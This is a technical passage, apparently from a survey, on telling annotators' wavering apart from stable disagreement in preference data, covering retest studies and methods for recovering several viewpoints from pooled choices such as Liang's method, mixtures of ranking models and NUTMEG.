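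Two of those papers compared different delays. One tested a week, two weeks and a month, and the other tested delays from a few minutes to a few days. In both, annotators became less consistent as the delay grew. They may have forgotten their earlier answers or changed their minds. The effect of forgetting should level off once people no longer remember the item, while opinions can keep changing, so testing more than one delay helps tell the two apart.

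Changing the order of the two responses when a question is repeated tests whether an annotator favours one position. An annotator who always picks the left response seems to have a firm preference if the repeat keeps the original order, and seems to change their mind every time if the repeat always reverses it. Randomising the order separately on each occasion avoids both errors and lets the developer compare same-order repeats with reversed ones. Any extra disagreement in the reversed repeats comes from position.

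Rewording an item tests whether the answer depends on phrasing, provided the meaning stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a rewording of "Is this response helpful?", but they reject changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" because it adds a criterion. The developer also needs to repeat some items exactly, because people who waver on an identical question will waver on a reworded one too. If 30% of annotators change their answer after a rewording and 18% do so on an exact repeat, the wording accounts for 12 percentage points.

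Attention checks have an obvious answer and test whether the annotator is reading at all. A developer should analyse them separately from repeated questions, because almost any attentive person passes an easy check twice, and counting these as repeats makes annotators look more consistent than they are on contested items. The opposite mistake is to treat a changed answer on a contested item as a failed attention check, which removes people who find the question hard.

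Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined several of these precautions in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Eight annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. Each annotator saw three pairs again, with the order reversed and at least 12 other items in between. As separate attention checks, the researchers included pairs of identical responses, which received the maximum rating 46 out of 48 times.

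On the repeats, annotators gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. No rating moved by more than one point. Different annotators, though, agreed only weakly about meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that they had stable but different ways of judging it. The repeats came within a single survey, so annotators may have remembered their earlier ratings. Similarity is also easier to rate consistently than preference when the responses are swapped, because a similarity rating should stay the same in either order.

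### What retests have found

Abercrombie and colleagues used four tasks: deciding whether a text is offensive, classifying its sentiment, judging whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), and deciding whether a word such as "it" refers to anything (anaphora). For each task, they chose 50 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The last column shows the stable share, calculated by applying the formula to their results.

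| Task | Two annotators agree | One annotator agrees with themselves | Stable share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 23% |

More than three quarters of the disagreement between annotators on these items was of a kind that also occurred between one annotator's own answers. The stable share was highest for entailment, which researchers usually consider objective, and not for offence or sentiment. These shares are rough because they come from only 16 people, and they are too low if some annotators changed their minds during the two weeks.

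Abercrombie and colleagues also hoped to classify individual items. They expected annotators to disagree with each other on both subjective and ambiguous items, but to contradict their own earlier answers only on the ambiguous ones. Two postdoctoral researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but these labels had no significant relationship to the agreement rates. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the two researchers often disagreed with each other before discussing the items, and with 16 annotators an item's self-agreement rate has a margin of error of about 20 points.

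Retests of preferences between AI responses are even smaller. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 73.9% of cases (34 of 46) where they had first called one response much better, and in 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it slightly better.

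Chance agreement here is lower than 50%, because participants could also say that the responses were about the same. In the main study they did so 18% of the time, so someone answering at random would pick the same side about 41% of the time. Slight preferences therefore probably carry some information. The gap between slight and strong preferences could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. The researchers nevertheless used only strong preferences to train and test their reward model, which left 291 of 673 comparisons. This probably makes the labels more reliable, but it also excludes real but mild preferences.

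In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) studied a question much closer to the care-home one. They asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, people changed their answers around 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult. Answers to value questions are therefore not necessarily less stable than answers in ordinary labelling tasks, although the frequent sessions gave people many chances to remember what they had said.

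Even an expert can label the same text differently when asked again. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Agreement on where segments began was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement on the labels was only 0.17 to 0.29, even though the expert had invented the labelling scheme. The label changes followed a pattern in two of the myths, where the expert tended to use the same sequence of functions but start each one a step earlier or later. The study had only one reader, so it can't show how common this is.

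In the same study, three AI models labelled the myths more consistently than the expert did, but that doesn't make their labels better. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) gives the same warning about an AI model that scored research papers more consistently than people did. A developer can make a model consistent just by turning off the randomness in its output. When Haldar and Hockenmaier did this with three models that checked summaries for factual errors, the models scored 1 to 3 points lower in accuracy than when the researchers took the majority answer from three runs with the randomness left on.

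### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for accidental repeats, where the same annotator had scored two similar prompts. They used a language model to measure similarity. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people scored AI responses, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were.

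Many of these pairs are not repeats of the same item. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had the same response. In the other 71, annotators gave different scores to different responses, as careful annotators often should. In a robustness check with a wider pool of PRISM pairs, 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) were inconsistent at the same similarity threshold. The rate stayed between 54% and 55% whether the prompts were only loosely similar or identical. PRISM participants often scored several models' answers to one prompt, so much of this inconsistency probably comes from differences between the answers.

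The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues expected annotators to score four of these pairs differently. In one of the four, annotators scored a request for students' personal details 23 points higher on average than a narrower request about how a school records grades. On the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of annotators' scores differed by more than 15 points.

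Even some of these pairs may not be equivalent. Two prompts ask how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits, but their average harm scores were 80 and 65. Random wavering would mostly cancel out across 91 annotators, so the difference in wording probably affected many of their scores. A pair about reverse-engineering an app is better evidence of wavering. Its average scores were about a point apart, yet 22% of annotators scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart.

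The most direct evidence is a set of 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt and the scores differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues judged the likely cause of each:

| Judged cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
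| Error in doing the task | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the table can't show how common non-attitudes are among annotators. The classification also depends heavily on content, because the researchers generally called a case a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a stable preference that someone might have about such an exchange. As you would expect, all 18 cases involving greetings and similar content fell into this group. Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values, and none of those was classified as a non-attitude. The evidence that people lack opinions about greetings is fairly good, but we can learn little from it about people who disagree over a father's freedom.

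The paper's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of majority harm verdicts. This result is based on an inconsistency ratio, not on repeats. The ratio compares how much an annotator's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random groups of prompts. A low ratio counts as consistent.

This measure can penalise careful judgment, because Li and colleagues designed PluriHarms to include prompts that range from harmless to dangerous. Suppose five prompts about self-harm run from a request for help to a request for methods. One annotator scores them 95, 100, 100, 95 and 100, a variance of 6. Another scores them 5, 25, 50, 80 and 100, a variance of about 1,200. If both annotators have a variance of 1,200 across random groups of prompts, their ratios are 0.005 and about 1. The first annotator then counts as highly consistent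 for giving every prompt on the topic an extreme score, while the second, who distinguished between the prompts, counts as no better than random.

That may help explain why the supposedly consistent annotators gave higher harm scores. The average gap between the more and less consistent halves was 13.2 points. Filtering out the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half that gap, or about 6.6 points, although the full gap is sometimes described as the effect of filtering.

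The published figure of 18.6% probably adds together two sets of changed verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators at random and took their majority verdict on each of the 150 prompts. Drawing only from the consistent half of the annotators, instead of from everyone, changed 17 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. Together these make 28 of 150, or 18.7%. Removing a random half of the annotators would be a useful comparison, because verdicts that are close to even might flip then too.

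### When the second answer depends on the first

Annotators who remember their first answer can make τ look larger than it is, as the example of the waverers showed. If a share r of annotators simply repeat their first answer, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\tau = \tau + 2r\,D_{\text{same}}$$

where D_same is how often annotators would contradict themselves without memory. The error is therefore largest where people waver most. It is zero if everyone holds a firm view, because those people would have repeated their answer anyway.

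Changes of mind have the opposite effect, because an annotator who sincerely favours A in March and B in April looks the same as one who slipped. The table shows this effect on the case of camps with slips, where 25% of people favour B and everyone slips 10% of the time. In the last row, 5% of all annotators move from A to B between the two rounds and another 5% move from B to A.

| Between the two rounds | One annotator gives two different answers | Estimated τ | Estimated slip rate | Estimated share favouring B |
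|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers stay independent | 18% | 0.48 | 10% | 25% |
| Half of annotators repeat their first answer | 9% | 0.66 | 5% | 28% |
| One in ten changes sides | 24% | 0.35 | 14% | 22% |

Both rounds still split 70–30 in every row, so comparing the totals won't reveal the problem. The totals would shift if most changes of mind went in the same direction, for example after a news story about neglect in care homes.

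A third round provides a better check, for the same reason that Converse needed three interviews. Suppose an annotator gives one answer twice and the other once. If slips are independent, the answer given once is equally likely to come first, second or third. If people change their minds and keep their new view, it will rarely come second. The same is true if they copy their latest answer from memory, so this check can show that the answers are dependent but not why. Waiting longer between rounds reduces the effect of memory but gives people more time to change their minds.

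Some people also vary their answers on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) asked people to choose between lotteries and told them that some questions would come several times in a row. A large majority still gave different answers to the same question. Many apparently preferred to spread their choices when neither option was clearly better. Forgetting can't explain the changes, and people had little time to change their minds.

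An annotator who is torn over the care-home question might also vote once for each side. The two answers would then match less often than independent coin tosses. In the undecided majority, where 40% prefer A and 60% have no preference, the true τ is 0.24. If half of the undecided people deliberately vote once each way, 45% of all annotators give two different answers, which is more than the 42% disagreement between different people. The estimate of τ is then −0.06. A variance can't be negative, so the analyst would know that something was wrong. If only a sixth of the undecided people did this, the estimate would be 0.14, which is also too low, but the analyst couldn't tell from its sign.

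Deliberate mixing also means that an annotator whose answers are inconsistent may have a stable attitude. Someone who finds the father's safety and his freedom equally important could choose each answer once this month and once next month. If the form had an option for "I am torn between these", they could choose it every time.

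## Recovering several viewpoints from pooled choices

Many preference datasets contain no repeats and don't record who cast which vote. Anonymous votes between two responses provably reveal only μ, the average lean, when we assume nothing about how people's answers to different items are related. An analyst who assumes more about that relation, or who offers more than two responses at a time, can sometimes recover the viewpoints behind a pooled dataset.

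Economists face the same problem with purchases. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, asks whether inconsistent choices come from people who pursue one preference imperfectly or from several preferences. Two older methods settle this by assumption. Houtman and Maks (1985) look for the one ranking of the options that explains the most choices, and they count all other choices as errors. Kalai and colleagues (2002) look for the smallest number of rankings that explains every choice, so nothing counts as an error. Liang's method lies between the two. It picks the number of preferences k that minimises

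$$k + \lambda\,\varepsilon_k$$

Here ε_k is the number of choices that the best set of k rankings leaves unexplained, and λ is the weight on each unexplained choice. Adding a ranking is worthwhile only if it explains more than 1/λ additional choices.

Suppose the care-home question again has a third response, C, the trial stay. The table shows two ways 100 annotators might vote, with λ set to 1/20.

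| Votes for A, B, C | Cost with one preference | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 28, 2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 70, 15, 15 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3 |

Both votes have thirty dissenters, but the method finds two preferences in the first and only one in the second. This is because people who share a viewpoint depart from the majority in the same direction, while careless people depart from it in different directions.

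Liang's example is a restaurant whose menu offers a varying selection of ten main dishes. Sometimes the menu also lists frog legs. Nobody orders them, but diners take them as a sign of a skilled chef and so prefer dishes that are hard to cook. Without frog legs on the menu, they prefer easy ones. Diners also make mistakes, and from a menu of three dishes they choose their favourite 86% of the time. The analyst sees the menus and the orders but doesn't know that frog legs matter.

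| Preferences allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders left unexplained | 53% | 7% | 4% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.04% |

If we assume that the diners share a single preference, more than half of their orders look like errors. Explaining nearly all of the orders takes six preferences, but four of those fit only mistakes. Adding the second preference reduces the share of unexplained orders by 46 percentage points, and each later one reduces it by no more than about three, which suggests two preferences and some noise. The same diners hold both preferences, in different circumstances, so finding two preferences doesn't establish that there are two groups of people.

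### When the method works

Liang proves that the method finds the true number of preferences K, with a probability that approaches 1 as data accumulate, if errors are rare and the preferences conflict often enough. Let p be an upper limit on the probability of an error. Let d measure the conflict: sort the error-free choices into groups of K, where everyone in a group chose a different option although all K of those options were available to each of them. Then d is the largest possible number of such groups divided by the number of choices. With n choices, the analyst should set λ = 1/(p̃n), where p̃ satisfies

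$$p \;\le\; \tilde p \;\le\; d\,(1-p)^K$$

The test must require a preference to explain more choices than errors could account for, but few enough that a real preference still passes. Since d is at most 1/K, the method tolerates fewer errors as the number of preferences grows. The error rate can be at most about 10% with five preferences and about 5% with ten.

This method is poorly suited to comparisons of two responses. Any ranking and its exact reverse together explain every possible vote between two responses, so the method never finds more than two preferences in such data. Whether it finds one or two depends on λ, and therefore on the analyst's belief about how often people slip. For the 70–30 vote on the care-home question, it finds two preferences if the analyst sets p̃ below 30% and one otherwise.

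### How many kinds of milk buyer?

Liang applied the method to data from Crawford and Pendakur's (2012) study of 500 Danish households, which recorded the amounts of six kinds of milk each household bought in a month and the prices. Crawford and Pendakur needed five preferences to explain every household's purchases. Liang reports how many households are left unexplained with one and two preferences, and the numbers for three and four can be calculated from the values of λ at which the solution changes.

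| Preferences | Households left unexplained | Households the last preference adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | – |
| 2 | 79 | 100 |
| 3 | about 26 | about 53 |
| 4 | about 8 | about 18 |
| 5 | 0 | about 8 |

If about 5% of purchases are errors, each preference should explain the purchases of more than 25 households, and only three preferences do. To accept the fourth, an analyst would have to believe that errors affect fewer than 3.6% of households, and for the fifth, fewer than 1.6%. Liang concludes that these last two probably capture errors. That is reasonable for a month of household shopping, but the eight households behind the fifth preference could also be a small group with unusual tastes. An analyst can't tell which from their purchases alone, and a developer who applies the same rule to preference data will discard any viewpoint rarer than the assumed error rate.

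The number of preferences is also much easier to determine than the preferences themselves. Suppose half of the annotators rank the care-home responses A, B, C and the other half B, A, C, and nobody makes a mistake. If B, C, A replaces the second ranking, the new pair still explains every choice that the old pair explained, but it also allows some people to prefer C to A. Liang proves that no set of three or more rankings is the only set of its size that fits the data, and that a set of two can be unique only if the favourite under each ranking comes last under the other. A method that penalises only the number of rankings will therefore tend to produce viewpoints that are more opposed than the real ones.

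One solution is to penalise the number of different choices that the rankings allow. Under suitable conditions, this recovers which choices people's preferences support, though not the rankings themselves. Another solution is to record the context of each choice, such as the age group of the person choosing. Liang shows that this can recover the exact preferences if each context corresponds to one preference and the data cover every context well enough.

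### Why opposite viewpoints cancel out

Developers who train reward models usually assume more than Liang does, because a reward model links a person's choices across items. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study a simple case in which each response has known features, ψ, such as how well it protects the father's safety and how far it respects his wishes. Each person has a list of weights, β, and their reward for a response is the weighted sum of its features. People then choose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, based on their own rewards.

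The goal is to learn how β is distributed across the population when each person makes one choice between two responses. A short proof shows that this is impossible, even with infinitely many people. Suppose half of the population has weights β and the other half has the opposite weights, −β. If z is the reward gap between two responses for the first half, it is −z for the second. With σ as the Bradley–Terry curve, the share of votes for the first response is

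$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(z) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-z) = \tfrac12\,\sigma(z) + \tfrac12\,(1-\sigma(z)) = \tfrac12$$

Every comparison is a tie, whatever β is. The votes look the same whether people have strong opposing views on safety and freedom, have weak opposing views, or choose at random because β is zero.

The same problem arises with uneven splits. If 75% of people have weights β and 25% have −β, the first response receives a share of 0.75σ(z) + 0.25(1 − σ(z)), or 0.25 + 0.5σ(z). A population in which half have weights β and the other half toss a coin gives the same share in every comparison, so an analyst couldn't tell whether a quarter of the population opposes the majority's values or nobody does. In general, pairwise votes depend only on how far the people with any given weights outnumber those with the opposite weights.

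Enough varied comparisons from each person would solve the problem. If we knew how likely one person was to choose each response in several pairs, we could convert the probabilities into reward gaps and solve for that person's β. This takes at least as many different pairs as there are features, and Chidambaram and colleagues expect a realistic reward model to have a very large number of features. Collecting that much data from each user is hard, and *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that even a platform with many comparisons in total may struggle to get repeated ones from any single user.

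### What a third response adds

Asking each person to choose once among three responses can reveal disagreement that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose half of the annotators rank A first, C (the trial stay) second and B third, and the other half have the reverse order. Each person's rewards for adjacent responses in their ranking differ by ln 9, so when choosing between those two, they pick the one they rank higher 90% of the time.

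| | A against B | A against C | B against C | Best of three: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed camps | 50% | 50% | 50% | 45%, 45%, 10% |
| Everyone picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

The compromise ties with A and B in pairwise comparisons because each camp prefers it to the response that camp likes least. But few people in either camp like the compromise best, so few choose it when offered all three.

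The reason lies in the shape of the choice probabilities. Suppose the responses are equally good except that one has an extra reward z, which is small and varies from person to person. The average share of people who choose that response is approximately

$$\text{two responses: } \tfrac12 + \tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}[z], \qquad \text{three responses: } \tfrac13 + \tfrac29\,\mathbb{E}[z] + \tfrac1{27}\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]$$

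With two responses, the z² term and all other even powers vanish, so the votes carry information about the average of z but not its spread. With three responses, the z² term remains, so the votes of a population with strong and opposite views differ from those of an indifferent one.

A theorem by Fox and colleagues (2012), which Chidambaram and colleagues restate, makes this precise. One choice per person among three or more options identifies the whole distribution of β if the following conditions hold:

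- People's choices follow the standard extension of Bradley–Terry to several options, with rewards that are linear in known features.
- Extreme weights are rare enough that the averages of the powers of β determine its distribution. Most common distributions, including the normal, satisfy this.
- The features of each option vary freely in every direction around zero.
- A person's weights are unrelated to the features of the options that person sees.

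Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach the same conclusion without using features. They model each response's utility as normally distributed across the population, and they let the utilities of different responses be correlated. A negative correlation between A and B means that people who especially like one tend to dislike the other. For three or more responses, infinitely many sets of averages and correlations produce the same pairwise votes. In the simplest case, all the averages are equal, so every pair again ties 50–50 whatever the correlations are. But best-of-three choices determine the averages and correlations uniquely, apart from the arbitrary zero point and scale of utility.

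Part of their argument can be applied by hand. The people who rank A first, C second and B third are those who prefer C to B but don't like C best. Their share is therefore the share who choose C over B minus the share who choose C out of all three. In the two opposed camps, this is 50% − 10% = 40%. The same subtraction gives 40% for the reverse ranking and 5% for each of the other four. If everyone picked at random, each ranking would have a share of 17%. This calculation needs both pairwise and three-way votes, but it assumes only that people choose the highest-ranked response on offer.

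### Do three-way choices help in practice?

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with simulated people who chose which of two or three phrases best described their personality. Of these people, 30% had one personality, 30% had its exact opposite, and 40% had an unrelated one. Each person made a single choice. The researchers ran EM-DPO, a method that sorts people into clusters and trains a model for each cluster. The table shows how often the best of the resulting models predicted each group's choices.

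| Training method | First personality | Its opposite | Unrelated personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate models, personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option helped with the two opposed groups, as the theory predicts. But the improvement over a coin toss was only about a third of that achieved when the researchers knew each person's personality, and accuracy for the unrelated group fell slightly. Some of the gain may also come from extra data rather than identification, because picking one phrase out of three reveals two comparisons instead of one. The simulated people followed the linear reward model exactly, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on real people.

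### Mixtures of ranking models

*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves a result that seems to contradict the impossibility proof. It considers a population with two types of people. Each type has its own Bradley–Terry scores for the same set of responses, and the analyst sees only pooled pairwise votes. If there are at least five responses and the votes cover every pair, the votes determine both sets of scores and the share of people in each type, except in special cases.

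Counting equations helps explain the threshold of five responses. With n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair's vote share gives one equation. There are 2n − 1 unknowns: n − 1 score gaps for each of the two types, plus the size of one type. Four responses give six equations for seven unknowns, while five give ten for nine. The full proof uses algebraic geometry because having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

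A model is strictly identifiable if the data determine its unknowns in every case, and generically identifiable if the exceptions have measure zero. A line on a sheet of paper has measure zero because a point chosen at random from the sheet has zero probability of landing exactly on it. According to Fang and colleagues, Zhao and Xia showed in 2019 that mixtures of Bradley–Terry models are not strictly identifiable. Zhang and colleagues' counterexample is another version of β and −β, with two equally large types whose scores are mirror images.

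So the theorem and the impossibility proof are compatible, but the theorem's exception for special cases matters for value disagreement. Mirror-image scores may be rare among random numbers, but they naturally describe a conflict in which one side wants something about as much as the other opposes it. Cases near the exception are also difficult. If two equally large camps have reward gaps of 2.2 and −2.0 between responses A and B, A wins 51% of the votes, and it would take about 10,000 votes on this pair just to distinguish that from a tie.

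The theorem also assumes that the population contains exactly two types, and Zhang and colleagues leave the case of more than two open. Most preference datasets lack the comparisons it requires, because they contain only one pair of responses per prompt. The result is more useful for ranking, say, ten language models that have all been compared with each other.

Rankings carry more information than pairs, because all the comparisons within a ranking come from one person. The usual model for rankings is Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry. It assumes that a person picks the best response from the full list, then the best of those remaining, and so on. Zhang and colleagues show that two types are generically identifiable from rankings of four responses. Fang and colleagues summarise results showing that up to six types are generically identifiable from rankings of eight responses, but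 that there are exceptions with five or more types. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) therefore urges analysts to be very careful when interpreting the types the model finds.

### Settling for a range

With four or more responses, even a complete set of anonymous choices may not determine how many people hold each ranking. Chambers and Turansick, in *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, give an example by Peter Fishburn with two populations:

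| Population | Half of the people rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| 2 | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

The two populations produce identical pooled choices from every possible menu of two, three or four responses. In both, half of the people prefer A to B and half prefer C to D. The populations differ in whether the people who prefer A to B are the same people who prefer C to D. An analyst can see each disagreement in the pooled choices but can't tell which preferences are held by the same people, which is a large part of what defines a viewpoint.

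Researchers can restore identification by ruling out some rankings in advance, but they usually have to rule out most of them. Chambers and Turansick prove that with n responses, the data can tell apart at most

$$(n-2)\,2^{n-1} + 2$$

rankings. For three responses this is 6, which is all of them. For five it is 50 out of 120, and for nine it is 1,794 out of 362,880.

Economists often respond to such problems with partial identification, which means reporting the range of answers that fit the data. *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* (Sher, Fox and colleagues, 2011) calculates these ranges with linear programming, finding the smallest and largest share of a given ranking among all populations that would produce the observed choices. In Fishburn's example, the share of people who rank the responses A, B, C, D could be anything from 0% to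 50%. Some quantities are still known exactly, such as how many people put each response first, second, third or last. One way to narrow the range to a single answer is to follow the same people across several menus.

If the analyst has only one menu, the number of options limits the number of types whose sizes can be identified. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the analyst knows which options each type might choose. The size of each type is then generically identifiable only if every type can be matched with a different option that it might choose. Two responses are therefore too few for three types, such as people who put safety first, those who put freedom first and those who are undecided. Even with enough options, the result takes each type's choice probabilities as given, so an unknown slip rate would still leave the size of each type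 unknown.

### When noise looks like a viewpoint

The case for three-way choices assumes that people waver on each response separately. In the model that Fox and colleagues use, each response gets its own independent random term. Suppose the three responses to the care-home question are A, a reworded copy of A, and B, and no annotator has a settled view. Each annotator chooses between safety and freedom at random, with equal odds, and those who choose safety then pick one of the two versions of A at random. B receives 50% of the votes and each version of A receives 25%.

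An analyst who assumes that random terms are independent would expect people with no settled view to choose each response a third of the time. Because the votes differ from this, the analyst would reject that explanation and look for different viewpoints. Two equally large camps, one firmly for B and one firmly against it, fit the votes perfectly and also fit the pairwise votes, which are all tied. The analyst would therefore mistake a population with no settled view for two committed camps.

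This happens because a three-way choice links several comparisons made by one person on one occasion. It shows that people who favour safety at that moment prefer both versions of A to B, but not whether they will still favour safety tomorrow. Kops and colleagues accept that a type in their model may be either a kind of person or a temporary state of one person. The correlations that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues recover are ambiguous in the same way. Repeated choices from the same people would resolve the ambiguity in this example.

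An oversimplified reward model can also create false viewpoints. Suppose everyone puts safety first if the father has already had an accident and freedom first if he hasn't. A linear model with no feature for accidents can't attribute the difference in choices to them, so it may divide people into a safety type and a freedom type, which is the same problem as in the frog-legs example. Chidambaram and colleagues say that identification with more general rewards is an open question, and that real preferences probably lie on a spectrum rather than falling into a few types.

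The responses must vary separately in how safe they are and how much they respect a person's wishes. If the safest response is always the one that respects those wishes least, votes show only the difference between the weights a voter puts on safety and on freedom. Someone who cares deeply about both then looks just like someone who cares about neither. Developers can write responses that meet this requirement. Unless users write their own prompts, developers can also assign prompts at random so that people's values are unrelated to the questions they see.

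Finally, the annotators' errors must not share a cause. In the first example of this section, Liang's method reported a second preference because B received 28 votes and C received 2. But B might have been the longest response, and tired annotators might have picked it for that reason. Careless votes that follow a shared cue concentrate on one response just as principled votes do, and a third response can distinguish them only if the cue and the viewpoint lead annotators to different responses.

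## Using annotator identity and group membership

If a dataset records who cast each vote, a developer can check whether someone who chose B on the care-home question also puts people's wishes before their safety on other questions. A viewpoint tends to recur on related items, while a slip is usually isolated. Suppose seven annotators judge five dilemmas about older relatives. In the table, S is a vote for the safer response and W a vote for the one that respects the relative's wishes.

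| Annotator | Care home | Driving | Surgery | Living alone | Diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | S | S | S | S | S |
| 4 | S | S | W | S | S |
| 5 and 6 | W | W | W | W | W |
| 7 | S | W | S | S | W |

The votes on driving and surgery both split 4 to 3, so they look the same without the first column. That column shows that one vote for W on surgery came from annotator 4, who otherwise always chose S, and that one vote for W on driving came from annotator 7, who follows no obvious pattern.

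Suppose 60% of annotators put safety first, 30% put wishes first and 10% choose at random, and that those with a viewpoint slip 10% of the time. An annotator has a 71% chance of being in the wishes-first group after one vote for W, and a 98% chance after five votes for W out of five. There is a 93% chance that annotator 4 puts safety first and slipped once. Annotator 7 has a 56% chance of putting safety first and a 40% chance of choosing at random. If annotator 7 judged fifteen more dilemmas and chose W at the same rate, the chance of random choice would rise to 98%. Carelessness can therefore take more votes to recognise than a consistent viewpoint.

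Different dilemmas can stand in for repeated questions only if an annotator answers them all from the same viewpoint. Someone who usually puts safety first may have a considered reason to choose W on the care-home question alone, perhaps after watching a parent decline in a home, and that vote would look the same as annotator 4's slip.

This kind of check is impossible with many datasets because they omit annotators' identities, as Omar, Dror and colleagues point out in *ALTRA-TEST* (2026). Information about annotators' groups is also scarce. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that more than half (78) give no demographic information about annotators. Thirty-three give annotators' ages, but only three give their political leanings.

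### One true label per group

MACE, a model that Dirk Hovy and colleagues published in 2013, estimates how careful each annotator is. It assumes that every item has one true label and that an annotator either gives that label or ignores it and makes a habitual choice. Annotators who often deviate from the likely true labels get low competence scores, so MACE would treat annotators 5 and 6 above as careless.

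Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, keep this structure but let each group of annotators have its own true label for each item. The developer has to say which group each annotator belongs to. The model then assumes that votes arise as follows:

1. Each group has one true label for each item. Before any votes come in, all labels are equally likely.
2. On each item, annotator j is careful with probability θ_j, which measures competence, and careless otherwise.
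3. A careful annotator always gives the group's true label.
4. A careless annotator ignores the item and gives label a with probability ξ_j(a), which reflects that person's habits.

If the group's true label is t, the chance that annotator j gives label a is therefore

$$P(a \mid t) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[a=t] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(a)$$

where **1**[a = t] is 1 if a is the true label and 0 otherwise. Ivey and colleagues call a label "spam" whenever it departs from the group's true label, whatever the cause.

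They fit the model with variational Bayes, a relative of the EM algorithm. The procedure starts with rough values for each annotator's competence and habits, and uses them to calculate how probable each true label is for each group and item, and how likely each vote is to be careless. It then updates the annotators' values and repeats the process until the results settle. The usual starting assumption about competence favours extremes, because many annotators are either careful nearly all the time or hardly ever.

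Suppose four people from a majority group choose A on the care-home question and one person from a minority group chooses B. Each has a competence of 0.8 and picks at random when careless, so each gives the right label 90% of the time. MACE would assign a 99.9% probability to A being the only true label and treat the vote for B as an error. NUTMEG would assign a 90% probability to B being the minority's label, because the majority's votes don't count towards it. This preserves the minority's answer, but a mistake by the only minority annotator would look like a disagreement between groups.

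### How well NUTMEG separates disagreement from carelessness

Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Each of the 500 items had two possible labels and received five votes, so each annotator labelled about 17 items on average. The researchers varied the share of items on which the groups disagreed from 0% to 100%, and the average rate of carelessness from 0% to 25%.

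In simulations, NUTMEG recovered most of the true labels for both groups. Majority voting, MACE, the Dawid–Skene model and two other methods recovered the majority's labels but did worse on the minority's as the groups disagreed more. NUTMEG's competence scores correlated with annotators' true competence at 0.81 on average, against 0.58 for MACE. The conditions favoured NUTMEG, because the simulated annotators behaved exactly as it assumes and it was given each annotator's group.

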